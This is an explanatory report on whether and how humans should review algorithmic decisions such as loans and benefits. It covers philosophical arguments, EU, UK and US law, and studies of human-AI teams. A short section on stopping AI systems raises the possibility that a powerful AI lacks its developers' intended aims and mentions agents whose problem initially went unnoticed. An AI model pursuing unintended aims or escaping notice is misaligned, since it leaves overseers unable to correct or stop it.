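Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, calls this ideal individual justice and argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve it. For example, a self-employed plumber's income might have fallen by half last year because she gave her brother a kidney. A credit model might include only the drop in income, while a loan officer could see that the donation caused it and won't be repeated.

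Solove and Matsumi add that automated decisions often rely too much on what is easy to measure, and that this changes the decision itself. The bank wanted to know whether the plumber would repay, but the model only calculates how often people with similar figures repaid.

But humans generalise too. The officer believes the plumber will recover because she has some idea of how people usually do after an operation. Huq points out that machines can use evidence about an individual and humans can rely on statistics, so the choice between individual and general evidence isn't a choice between humans and machines. An unusual fact also often makes no difference to the result. If a benefit legally depends only on income and the number of children, an official can't take a kidney donation into account either.

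Huq also replies that if a model often lacks an important fact, its developers should add that fact for everyone. A manager who overrules the model for one plumber does not improve it for the next applicant who has been ill.

This works only for facts that someone has thought of. An officer can recognise that a kidney donation matters even if nobody at the bank has ever discussed one. Language models may narrow this advantage, since they can read an applicant's letter and respond to details that no form covers. But a language model learned to do this from earlier text, so it wouldn't satisfy Binns's strict definition of individual justice, though the officer probably wouldn't either.

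Evidence about the individual matters most when a decision assigns blame. Suppose 90% of the passengers on a tram don't buy tickets, and a court fines one of them based only on that figure. She would be fined with or without a ticket, so the fine gives her no reason to buy one. Huq uses similar reasoning to argue that statistics about a group can support a prediction but can't deter anyone. But this is a reason to require evidence about the passenger, not a human judge, since a machine could scan her ticket.

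Individual justice also conflicts with treating like cases alike. If one officer makes an exception for a kidney donor and her colleague doesn't, two people in the same situation get different answers. A bank could reduce this problem by letting the model handle ordinary applications and sending unusual ones to a few people who compare their decisions. But applicants would have to speak up about their circumstances, because a model with no record of the kidney donation would process the plumber's application as an ordinary one.

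### Decisions that citizens can follow and contest

A tax office can take money from someone who never agreed to deal with it, so it needs a kind of justification that a bank doesn't. Philosophers call a public procedure legitimate if it has the right to exercise power over people. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher (2016) argues that algorithms threaten this legitimacy. Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean a system of government in which algorithms shape and limit how people take part, rather than one in which computers seize power.

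People disagree about what makes a procedure legitimate. Some judge it only by its results, and others only by how it treats people. Danaher thinks both matter. A court judged only by its results could mistreat witnesses whenever that made its verdicts more accurate, and one that only had to treat people well could keep reaching terrible verdicts.

Danaher builds on an argument by the philosopher David Estlund about rule by experts. If good results make government legitimate, and some people know better than others how to get them, then government seems more legitimate when those people are in charge. Estlund presented this as a threat to democracy. Danaher sees a similar threat if algorithms turn out to know best. The argument against handing them power is roughly this:

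1. A public decision is fully legitimate only if citizens can understand how officials reached it and take part in the process.
2. People can't understand how some algorithms reach their results.
3. So decisions based on those algorithms aren't fully legitimate, however good the results.

Danaher separates this problem from secrecy about personal data, which is a privacy issue. A government could publish all the information it has about its citizens and explain how it collected the information, and still use an algorithm too complicated for anyone to follow.

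*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* replies that opacity makes a decision illegitimate only when it leads the government to violate people's rights or its own obligations. Suppose a benefits office stops a man's payments and can't tell him why. On this view, the wrong might be that he can't appeal effectively, and the opacity matters because it causes that wrong.

Danaher could answer that the two are hard to separate in practice, since the man can't challenge a reason nobody can give him. But human institutions have the same problem. Huq notes that a defendant with no legal training may find a criminal court as baffling as an algorithm, and that officials make many decisions without giving reasons. The United States Supreme Court, for example, usually doesn't explain why it declines to hear a case.

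Putting a human in charge may not restore legitimacy. Danaher warns that if a system's reasoning is too complex for people to understand, its human supervisors may be poorly equipped to question its results. A letter signed by such a supervisor does not help a citizen understand the decision. Danaher also doubts that societies can either resist such systems or adapt to them without giving up other things they value.

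That pessimism may be excessive, since an agency can disclose a good deal about even an opaque algorithm. If a benefits office published its algorithm's error rate, for example, citizens could also take part by debating whether the office should use it at all. But someone whose payments have stopped would still need an official who can examine the case and restart the payments.

### The power to stop a system

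The argument from safety concerns whole systems more than single cases:

1. Nobody can yet be sure that a powerful AI system has the aims its developers intended, or that it won't make serious mistakes.
2. If something does go wrong, people can limit the damage only if they can correct or stop the system.
3. Keeping that ability usually costs less than the damage it could prevent.
4. So people should keep it, even if they seldom use it.

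A rough calculation shows why an unused switch can be worth paying for:

yearly value of the switch = chance of serious failure × damage prevented − yearly cost

Suppose a system has a 2% chance each year of a failure that would cost £200 million, and a working switch would limit the loss to £20 million. The switch would save an average of £3.6 million a year (2% of £180 million), or £2.6 million after subtracting its own cost of £1 million a year. Yet there is about an 82% chance that nobody will need it in the next ten years. An accountant looking back on such a decade might easily conclude that the money had been wasted.

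The switch would be worthless only if people could be nearly certain that the system wouldn't fail. Years of good behaviour are evidence that failure is less likely in familiar conditions, but weaker evidence about new ones. The damage a system could do may also grow as it becomes more capable. In the example, if the chance of failure fell to 0.2% while the damage prevented rose to £1.8 billion, the switch would be worth the same as before.

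People may also shut a system down when they shouldn't. A hospital might turn off an excellent diagnostic system after one well-publicised death, and more patients might die as a result. This is a real danger because people quickly lose confidence in algorithms that make mistakes. The hospital could reduce it by deciding in advance what would justify a shutdown, and by making the first step a short pause. A mistaken pause means a few days of worse diagnoses, while failing to stop a dangerous system could cause irreversible harm.

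An off switch is also useless if nobody notices the problem, as happened at first with OpenAI's agents. Safety is therefore as much a reason to monitor AI systems as to keep the power to stop them.

The need to be able to correct AI decisions doesn't usually justify having a human decide every case. Huq accepts that a liberal democracy benefits from having somewhere to revise and second-guess authority, but argues that this doesn't have to be a human decision. If a bank can quickly withdraw its credit model, having an officer sign each loan doesn't make lending much safer.

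Lethal force is different because nobody can correct the decision afterwards. Huq also suggests that keeping a human involved in drone strikes could slow their use, and that governments might be obliged to do so if it didn't seriously harm their war effort.

### Who pays for insisting on a human?

If a machine makes fewer mistakes than a human, some people will suffer because a human decided. Suppose a bank's model wrongly refuses 5% of applicants who would have repaid, and its officers wrongly refuse 8%. Out of 10,000 such applicants, the officers would turn away 300 more than the model. Those 300 won't know that the model would have approved them, so they are unlikely to campaign against human decisions.

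Huq gives the example of Flint, Michigan, which in 2018 stopped using a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from the community, the city went back to having people choose where to look, and they found defective pipes far less often.

Human discretion can also bring bias. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal sentencing guidelines, which Huq describes as a very simple algorithm, no longer bound judges. Differences between judges' sentences then rose sharply and nearly doubled in some places. Some studies found that racial disparities grew too. Huq admits that the old guidelines had faults, and that unequal sentences don't by themselves prove the new system is worse. But anyone who expects human discretion to make sentencing fairer has to explain these results.

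The hardest case for Huq is that of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman described in a book by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Taylor was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her by mistake. The error came to light only when one conscientious official looked into her case. It seems obvious that everyone in Taylor's position should have the right to such an official.

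Huq replies that the official's mistakes count too. A model might refuse 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. If all 1,000 appeal, the official might reverse 60 of the wrong refusals but also 90 of the 900 correct ones. That would leave 40 of the model's mistakes and add 90 new ones, raising the total from 100 to 130. The official would have decided 87% of the appeals correctly and still made the results worse. Huq also cites research in which probation officers' overrides made predictions of reoffending less accurate.

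Appeals may not help the right people either. Huq expects the wealthy and well informed to appeal more often, whether or not they have a good case. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the example of rich parents who complain about low grades their children deserved. If teachers give in, grades become less accurate overall, and the benefit goes to the families who needed it least.

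These calculations assume that all mistakes are equally bad. If wrongly refusing someone is twice as bad as wrongly helping them, the model's 100 mistakes count as 200. After the appeals, the 40 remaining wrong refusals count as 80 and the 90 new mistakes as 90, for a total of 170, so the same reviewer now does more good than harm. Huq rightly warns against assuming that wrongly helping people does no harm, because a wrongly released prisoner may commit a violent crime and money wrongly paid in benefits could have gone to someone in need. The case against appeals therefore depends on the type of decision, and it looks much weaker for housing than for bail.

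### A right to a well-calibrated machine

Huq would still protect people like Taylor, by giving them a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". The system making the decision shouldn't rely on flawed training data, and it should meet its industry's usual performance standards and respect privacy, equality and due process (fair legal procedure). This is broader than the statistical meaning of "well calibrated", which is that a model's probabilities are accurate, so that about 20 out of every 100 people to whom it gives a 20% risk of default do default.

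On this view, whether the system was a bad one matters more than whether it made a mistake about Taylor. If it regularly mixed people up, the government should have to fix it for everyone. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* summarises this as a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

Huq's position applies only to government decisions that officials make in large numbers, such as those about welfare and bail, where there is enough past data to make good predictions. He opposes using machines where there is nothing suitable to measure. Critics say this is true of teaching, for example, because no single number captures a teacher's contribution. Huq also thinks machines are unsuitable for ethical questions, which would leave most of what happens in a trial to humans. He and the defenders of juries therefore disagree more about why humans should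 try criminal cases than about whether they should.

If auditors improve the system next year under this proposal, other people will get housing, but Taylor needs somewhere to live now. She also can't easily tell whether the system is badly calibrated, because she sees only her own result. Huq worries that correcting single cases could delay better solutions, but an agency can correct Taylor's record right away and also use her complaint to look for the same error in other files. Huq accepts that individual reviews might help uncover wider problems.

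### What makes human control meaningful

All these arguments assume that a human who has the final say really controls the decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer a test of this. Their work grew out of the debate on autonomous weapons, in which many governments and campaigners agreed that "meaningful human control" should be kept but didn't define it exactly.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted a theory of free will by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone who stays indoors because of a severe phobia, even when a neighbour needs help, may not be responsible, because a very good reason to go out wouldn't have moved her. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea from one person's mind to a whole system of people and machines, and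 set two conditions for meaningful human control.

**Tracking** means that the system responds to the relevant facts and human moral reasons. If these had been different, the result would have changed accordingly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did very well, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow. It would label a husky in snow as a wolf. A credit model that scores people by their postcode may make the same kind of mistake, and its good average results could hide it.

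**Tracing** means that people can trace the outcome back to at least one human who designed or used the system and properly understood it. That person can be responsible because of an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control her car when she crashes, but she is responsible because she chose to drink knowing she would drive. Similarly, a manager may be responsible for a refusal she never saw if she chose to use a model she knew was unreliable.

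Suppose a bank employee has to confirm 300 refusals before lunch. To check for tracking, we can ask whether she would still have confirmed one applicant's refusal if the file had shown three loans repaid on time. If so, she adds nothing to the system's ability to respond to reasons. The model may respond to them without her, but if it is tracking postcodes instead, she won't correct it.

She may fail the tracing condition as well. She didn't choose the model or the number of cases, and perhaps nobody has told her what mistakes the model tends to make. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that users should check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers should make such checks possible. She may therefore share some responsibility if she knew the job was impossible and said nothing. If the designers didn't make such checks possible, responsibility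 may lie with them or with the manager who set the workload. Every refusal has a name on it, but if none of these people understood the model, nobody meets the condition.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes human oversight as central to efforts to regulate the algorithms governments use, so it matters whether the people overseeing them can do more than click to approve a decision.

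A system can meet both conditions without a human involved in each case. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow it to respond to the reasons of its designers, or of the legislators who set its goals, rather than those of the person operating it. A bank might therefore have meaningful control over fully automated loans if its model responded to the relevant reasons and a manager understood the model's limits.

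That would give the applicant no control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that a system under meaningful human control can still serve bad goals, and that people may disagree about which moral reasons are relevant. A model that carries out a greedy bank's policy might pass the test if only the bank's reasons counted. Whether the applicant's reasons count too is a moral question that the tracking condition doesn't settle.

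### Which arguments need a human in every case?

The arguments support different arrangements, and some would survive great improvements in AI while others wouldn't.

| Argument | Must a human decide every case? | What else might be enough? | Does it lose force as AI improves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans make fewer mistakes | Only where this is true | A more accurate system | Yes |
| Responsibility | No | A person who understands the system and answers for its use | Only if AI also becomes more predictable |
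| Respect | Yes, for criminal punishment | The choice of a human for more routine decisions | No |
| Individual justice | No | An appeal to someone who can make exceptions | Partly |
| Legitimacy | No | Public information about the system and an effective appeal | Only if AI also becomes easier to understand |
| Safety | Only if nobody could reverse the harm, as with lethal force | Monitoring and the power to stop the system | Only if the risk falls faster than the possible damage grows |

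Only the argument from respect gives a lasting reason for a human to decide every case, and it applies only to a small group of decisions. People who reject mercy as part of justice won't accept it even for those. Safety could also require a human to make every irreversible decision, but this reason would weaken if machines were shown to be better at avoiding terrible mistakes.

An appeal isn't always a good substitute for an earlier human decision. It comes too late for a patient who died because an AI stopped her treatment, and is little use to someone too ill or frightened to complain. In these cases, a human should review the decision before it takes effect, even if the argument for involving a human would otherwise require only an appeal.

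For an ordinary loan, the arguments for human oversight support having a manager who understands the model and can withdraw it, and a reviewer with the time and authority to reverse a refusal. They don't require an officer to decide each application. A bank that pays someone to confirm 300 refusals in a morning doesn't satisfy any of these arguments, even though a human is involved in every case.

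## What does the law require of human review?

A bank that pays someone to confirm 300 refusals in a morning may be complying with the law, depending on where the bank is and how courts and regulators interpret words such as "solely" and "meaningful". EU data protection law restricts decisions that a machine makes alone, while the EU's AI Act sets standards for the people who oversee high-risk systems. The UK has loosened its version of the data protection rule, and US states mostly write separate rules for particular professions.

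### Decisions based solely on automation

The EU's main rule on automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's introductory notes give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

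There are three exceptions. A company may automate such a decision if:

- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights
- the person has explicitly consented

A bank would probably rely on the contract or consent. It could argue that it can't handle thousands of online applications a day without automation, though an applicant could answer that banks lent money for centuries before computers. Consent is doubtful if the bank offers no other way to apply, because the GDPR requires consent to be freely given.

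Under either exception, the bank must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. It also faces tighter limits on using sensitive data, such as her health or ethnicity. But Article 22 doesn't specify what the reviewer must know or how long the reviewer must spend on the case. It also doesn't expressly give the reviewer the power to reverse the decision, although the applicant's right to contest it would mean little without that power.

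Article 22 therefore bars a bank from letting AI decide alone if applicants can't reach a person. If an exception applies, the AI may decide as long as applicants can appeal to a person. If an officer makes the decision, Article 22 normally doesn't apply, so a refused applicant can't use it to demand a second opinion.

This gives banks a reason to add an officer who does very little. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, describes processing as automated when it happens "without human intervention". Taken literally, that description would let a company avoid Article 22 by having an employee click once. Europe's data protection authorities rejected that reading in joint guidance adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. They said the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and a company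 can't avoid the rule by inventing a human role. The guidance is influential, but it doesn't bind courts.

### When the credit score is the decision

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, has made it even harder to avoid Article 22 by adding a human to the process. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, concerned a woman, OQ, whom a lender refused a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it treated the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the lending decisions.

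The Court held that the score could itself be the automated decision. It read "decision" broadly, to include the result of calculating someone's ability to pay. SCHUFA produced the score automatically, and the score significantly affected OQ because the German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

Otherwise, the Court reasoned, applicants like OQ would have nobody to ask for an explanation. The agency knows how it calculated the score but could say that it decided nothing, and the bank that makes the decision generally doesn't know how the agency arrived at the score.

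The judgment also describes Article 22 as a "prohibition in principle", so a company can break it even if no applicant complains. A credit agency whose scores count as decisions needs one of the three exceptions, and the German court seriously doubted whether German law provided a valid one.

After this judgment, a credit agency's score may count as the decision under Article 22 even when a loan officer signs off on it. It does count if she turns down nearly everyone with a low score, but probably doesn't if she regularly approves people with low scores because of what she finds in their files. The Court set no percentage for telling these cases apart.

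The law is less clear when a bank builds its own model. The bank then both calculates the score and makes the decision, so there is no gap between agency and bank. An applicant could still argue that the Court's broad reading of "decision" covers the bank's score, whoever signs the letter.

### What counts as an explanation

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. In 2025 the Court of Justice explained what this means in a case where an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which made the assessment, didn't adequately explain it.

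The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company using automated credit assessment must describe the procedure it actually used, so that the customer can understand which of their data it used and how (press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it. The Court suggested telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

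A company can't withhold information simply by calling its method a trade secret, as SCHUFA did with OQ. It must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. National laws can't set a general rule that exempts trade secrets from disclosure.

### What an overseer must be able to do

The AI Act applies even when a human makes the final decision. It sets duties for "high-risk" systems. *Essential Services*, a European Commission page of examples, classifies systems that score people's creditworthiness to support a lending decision as high-risk, including when an agency passes the score to a bank. It also classifies a system that flags suspicious benefit claims as high-risk, even though an official investigates each one, because a flag can delay or suspend someone's payments.

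Under Article 14 of the Act, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists five things that the people overseeing a system must be able to do. For a loan officer, they might work like this:

1. **Understand and monitor the system.** She should know, for example, that the model has seen few self-employed applicants, and be able to notice when it starts behaving oddly.
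2. **Stay aware of automation bias**, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.
3. **Interpret the output correctly.** A score of 70 could mean a 70% chance of repaying the loan, or that she has a better record than 70% of applicants.
4. **Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.** She can approve an applicant whom the model rejected.
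5. **Intervene or stop the system safely**, with a stop button or something similar. Applications might then wait for an officer to read them.

Article 14 requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves room for argument about how much training or information is enough. It also doesn't require the officer to review every loan. A bank could let its model decide while a supervisor monitors it, although Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply to the refusals.

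The one exception is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless the system is used for policing, migration, border control or asylum and this requirement counts as disproportionate under the law.

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a bank that deploys a credit model must assign oversight of the model to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The bank must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them.

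*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises this division of duties, arguing that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address how a system's design and context cause automation bias. For instance, a developer can put a warning about bias on the officer's screen, but the bank decides whether she has to check 20 files or 300.

The AI Act gives an applicant refused by a bank the right to an explanation, but not the right to have a person reconsider her case. The European Commission's *Article 86* lets her ask the bank what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 covers decisions an officer made based on the AI's output. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

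These rules mostly don't cover appeals. The European Commission doesn't count software that manages complaints about loan decisions as high-risk if it doesn't assess creditworthiness. If a bank used one AI to score applicants and another to sort their complaints, the duties above would therefore apply only to the first.

### When these duties begin

Banks don't yet have to meet the AI Act's oversight requirements. The requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July, postponed them. According to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, including those for credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products such as medical devices.

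The delay may not apply to the right to an explanation, which is in Article 86. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the delay as covering sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, and Article 86 is in the ninth. But the delayed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so an applicant who asked for an explanation before December 2027 could face a dispute about whether the right applied to her bank's model.

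The GDPR may change as well. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies use the contract exception even when a human could have made the decision. That would defeat the argument that banks don't need automation because they managed without it for centuries. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states had agreed their position on amending data protection law. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations will begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position. Until the negotiations finish, Article 22 applies in its original form.

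### How the UK changed its rules

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* lists as 22A to 22D.

One change makes the rules harder to get around. The old restrictions applied only when there was "no human involvement", according to guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator (*What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*). Under the new law, a decision is solely automated if there is no *meaningful* human involvement. A company assessing this must consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision by profiling the person. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

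The other change gives companies more freedom. The old law prohibited significant automated decisions unless one of the three exceptions applied. The new law keeps a similar restriction mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. A British bank that uses only income and repayment history no longer has to show that automation is necessary or get the applicant's explicit consent. It can rely on an ordinary legal ground for using personal data, such as its legitimate business interests.

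In return, the bank must tell the applicant about the decision and let her comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. An EU bank must do much the same, but it must also justify automating the decision.

### American rules, profession by profession

No general American law gives people a right to human review. Federal law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, or that they can ask for those reasons. An applicant can therefore find out why a bank that uses AI refused her, but she can't make anyone reconsider. Colorado's AI Act, as first passed in 2024, would have let her appeal to a human where technically feasible, but lawmakers postponed it before it took effect.

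Most of the new rules cover other fields. Khan sorts them into four groups, according to how much they leave to the human.

The weakest laws require only that a human be involved. A 2025 Virginia law, for example, prevents AI from making critical decisions in criminal justice without some kind of "human involvement". A Kentucky law on public services requires human review only for some risk levels or uses. Other provisions exempt an organisation from disclosing that it used AI if a human reviews the document. Khan warns that "even a cursory review can become an escape clause".

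A second group gives workers authority over the AI. A 2025 federal bill would let health workers override a computer's recommendation if they judged this best for the patient. A California bill on critical infrastructure would give workers "unimpeded authority" to override an AI. An earlier version of the California bill also banned performance targets that might pressure workers to agree with the AI. That ban mattered because workers who lose a bonus for frequent overrides have less control over the AI, even if they are formally allowed to override it.

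Khan's third group requires reviewers to gather their own evidence. A California bill on hiring, firing and promotion, which Khan described in August 2026, would let employers use an algorithm's recommendation only as an aid and would require a human to corroborate it independently. In September 2026, California enacted a law against firing decisions made by AI alone. A Washington bill would require schools to investigate before disciplining a student an algorithm has flagged.

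The fourth group reserves certain tasks for humans. An Illinois bill lists nursing tasks that AI may not perform, such as assessing patients and deciding whether to discharge them. A Texas law bans using algorithms to deny healthcare benefits.

Since 2025, California has let health insurers use AI when reviewing claims, but only a licensed doctor or other qualified health professional may refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. That person must consider the patient's medical history, her circumstances and her own doctor's recommendation. Washington passed a law in 2026 that also requires a doctor to review any denial of care by an algorithm.

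### How the rules compare

| Rule | When a human enters | What the human must know | Whether the human can override | Who can demand the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 and its UK replacement | After an automated decision | Not specified | Not stated, but the person can contest the decision | The person the decision is about |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | While the system is in use, but not necessarily in each case | The system's limits, how to read its output, and the risk of automation bias | Yes, and can also stop the system | Not the person affected, though regulators can enforce the duties |
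| Virginia's criminal justice law | Before the AI's output becomes a decision | Not specified | Not specified | Nobody has to ask |
| California's health insurance law | Before the insurer refuses care | The patient's history and circumstances | Yes, because the human decides | Nobody has to ask |
| California's bill on employment decisions | Before the employer acts | Independent evidence about the worker | Yes, because the AI may only assist | Nobody has to ask |

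A review on request gives the person affected some control, because she decides whether it happens and can tell the reviewer what the computer missed. California's insurance law doesn't require the patient to do anything, but it relies on her records containing the relevant facts.

### Would a quick sign-off comply?

If the bank employee has four hours to confirm her 300 refusals, she can spend 48 seconds on each. Whether that satisfies the law depends on the wording of the rule.

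Under a literal reading of "solely", the bank has avoided Article 22 of the GDPR, because a person took part in every decision. The applicants then lose the right to have someone reconsider their refusals, which leaves them worse off than if the bank had used no human. Under the data protection authorities' reading, the employee's role is only a token, so the bank still needs an exception and must offer a review. If the scores come from an agency like SCHUFA and determine nearly every decision, the employee's sign-off probably makes no difference under either reading.

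In the UK, the bank would have to argue that 48 seconds of review amounts to meaningful involvement. It might succeed for a file with one decisive fact, such as an applicant who is under 18. It would struggle if the model had used hundreds of details that the employee never saw. The number of refusals she reverses would be useful evidence but not proof, since she might reverse none if the model was always right. The bank could test her by adding a few files with obvious errors to those she reviews.

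The AI Act would raise the different question of whether the employee had the training, authority and support to oversee the model. The Act sets no minimum time per file, but a regulator could still conclude that nobody working at that speed can interpret a score correctly or resist automation bias.

The sign-off might satisfy a rule like Virginia's, if that rule covered loans, because a human was involved. It almost certainly wouldn't satisfy a rule like the one in California's employment bill, because the employee gathered no evidence of her own.

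At ten minutes a file, a meaningful review of 300 refusals would take 50 hours instead of four. A British bank could avoid most of that extra work by dropping the sign-off, admitting that the decisions are automated, and reviewing only the cases of applicants who ask. If one in ten asked, the reviews would take five hours. Those 30 applicants would get a proper review, and the other 270 would lose a sign-off that takes 48 seconds.

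## Does human review make decisions better?

A ten-minute review of a refused loan is better than a 48-second sign-off only if the reviewer corrects more mistakes than she makes. Laws that require human review are mostly based on the assumption that she will. In experiments, whether reviewers do so depends largely on whether people are better at the task than the AI. Outside the laboratory, some reviewers hardly look at the cases.

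### When overriding an AI helps

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. Huq imagines a reviewer who corrects 60 of the errors but also reverses 90 of the 900 sound decisions, which leaves 130 errors. A more careful reviewer who corrects the same 60 errors but reverses only 30 sound decisions leaves 70. A bank that counted only the errors each reviewer corrected would rate the two equally.

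Review reduces errors only if it corrects more than it adds:

share of errors corrected × number of errors > share of sound decisions reversed × number of sound decisions

In this example there are nine sound decisions for every error, so review reduces the number of errors only if the reviewer is more than nine times as likely to reverse an error as a sound decision. The first reviewer was six times as likely (60% against 10%), and the second was 18 times as likely (60% against 3.3%).

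This gets harder as the AI improves, because there are fewer errors to find and more sound decisions to reverse by mistake. The last column of the table shows how many sound decisions a reviewer who corrects 60% of the errors can reverse before her mistakes cancel out her corrections.

| AI's errors per 1,000 decisions | How many times as likely she must be to reverse an error as a sound decision | Sound decisions she can reverse before she does more harm than good |
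|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 120 |
| 100 | 9 | 60 |
| 50 | 19 | 30 |
| 10 | 99 | 6 |

The careful reviewer reversed one sound decision in 30, but she still reduced the total number of errors when the AI made 100. If the AI made only ten errors and she caught the same share of them, she would correct six and add 33, raising the total from 10 to 37. She would probably catch a smaller share, because developers tend to fix the obvious errors first.

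A simpler way to check a reviewer of yes-or-no decisions is to see whether more than half of her overrides are right. Only 40% of the first reviewer's were, compared with two-thirds of the second's. This test treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they often aren't. It also doesn't work when there are more than two possible answers, because a doctor who rightly rejects an AI's diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one.

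### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people, the AI, and the two together performed. In more than 95% of the combinations, a human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the results are good evidence about the value of giving a human the final say.

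On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than people or AI, whichever was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The first comparison matters to a bank that has to keep its loan officers and is deciding whether to give them a model, but the second matters more if the bank could let the model decide alone and is considering adding an officer.

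The average hides large differences between experiments.

| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of human and AI |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| AI better than humans alone | −0.54 |
| Humans better than AI alone | +0.46 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 (not significantly different from zero) |

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which the same kind of participants worked with equally accurate AI on different tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. Over 1,000 reviews, people working with the AI would introduce 40 more errors than they corrected. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73%, and people with the AI 90%.

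The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People and the AI may also have tended to make mistakes on different birds, giving each more chances to make up for the other's errors.

Either way, the pattern is a problem for human review, since organisations often adopt an AI because it does a task better than their staff. Green points out that the same staff then have to check the AI's work, and that judging someone else's prediction can be harder than making one's own.

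More capable AI doesn't seem to have solved this problem. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, examined 1,955 results from 420 papers on experiments with generative AI and found that people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the 171 results that also covered AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone (confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). That loss is bigger than in 2024, but the two confidence intervals overlap, and leaving out unusual experiments reduces it to 0.20.

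AI agents did most of the work for the 2026 analysis, including finding the papers and extracting the numbers. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage and say larger independent checks are needed. However, the 2026 analysis's main findings closely match those of the 2024 analysis, which covered an almost entirely different set of experiments.

Both analyses measure average performance, but improving the average isn't the only reason to have a reviewer. Someone who adds a few small errors each week but once prevents a disaster may be well worth paying, and an experiment with 20 hotel reviews would not detect that benefit.

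### Giving the reviewer the right cases

In most of the decision experiments, the human and the AI both made the whole decision. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different parts of it. This result is exploratory, because the experiments with divided work may have differed in other ways. The 2024 analysis included only three such experiments, too few to be conclusive.

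The override rule shows why dividing the work could help. Suppose 80 of an AI's 100 errors fall among the 200 applications where its confidence is lowest. Huq's reviewer corrects 60% of errors and reverses 10% of sound decisions. If she reviews only those 200 cases, she corrects 48 errors and adds 12, so the total falls from 100 to 64. When she reviewed every application, the total rose to 130. She may do worse on borderline cases than on easy ones, but the total would still fall if her rates were somewhat worse than these.

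*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes systems that propose a set of possible answers instead of one, with a guaranteed minimum chance that the right answer is among them. If the set contains a single answer, the system goes ahead with it, and if there are several, a human picks one. In some tests of these systems, people who had to choose from the set made more accurate decisions than people who could choose any answer.

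Sending only uncertain decisions to a human reviewer works only if the AI's confidence scores are low when it is likely to be wrong. If a model refused everyone from a particular village with high confidence, those applications would never reach the reviewer, so a bank would still need to check some of the high-confidence decisions.

### Trusting the AI too much or too little

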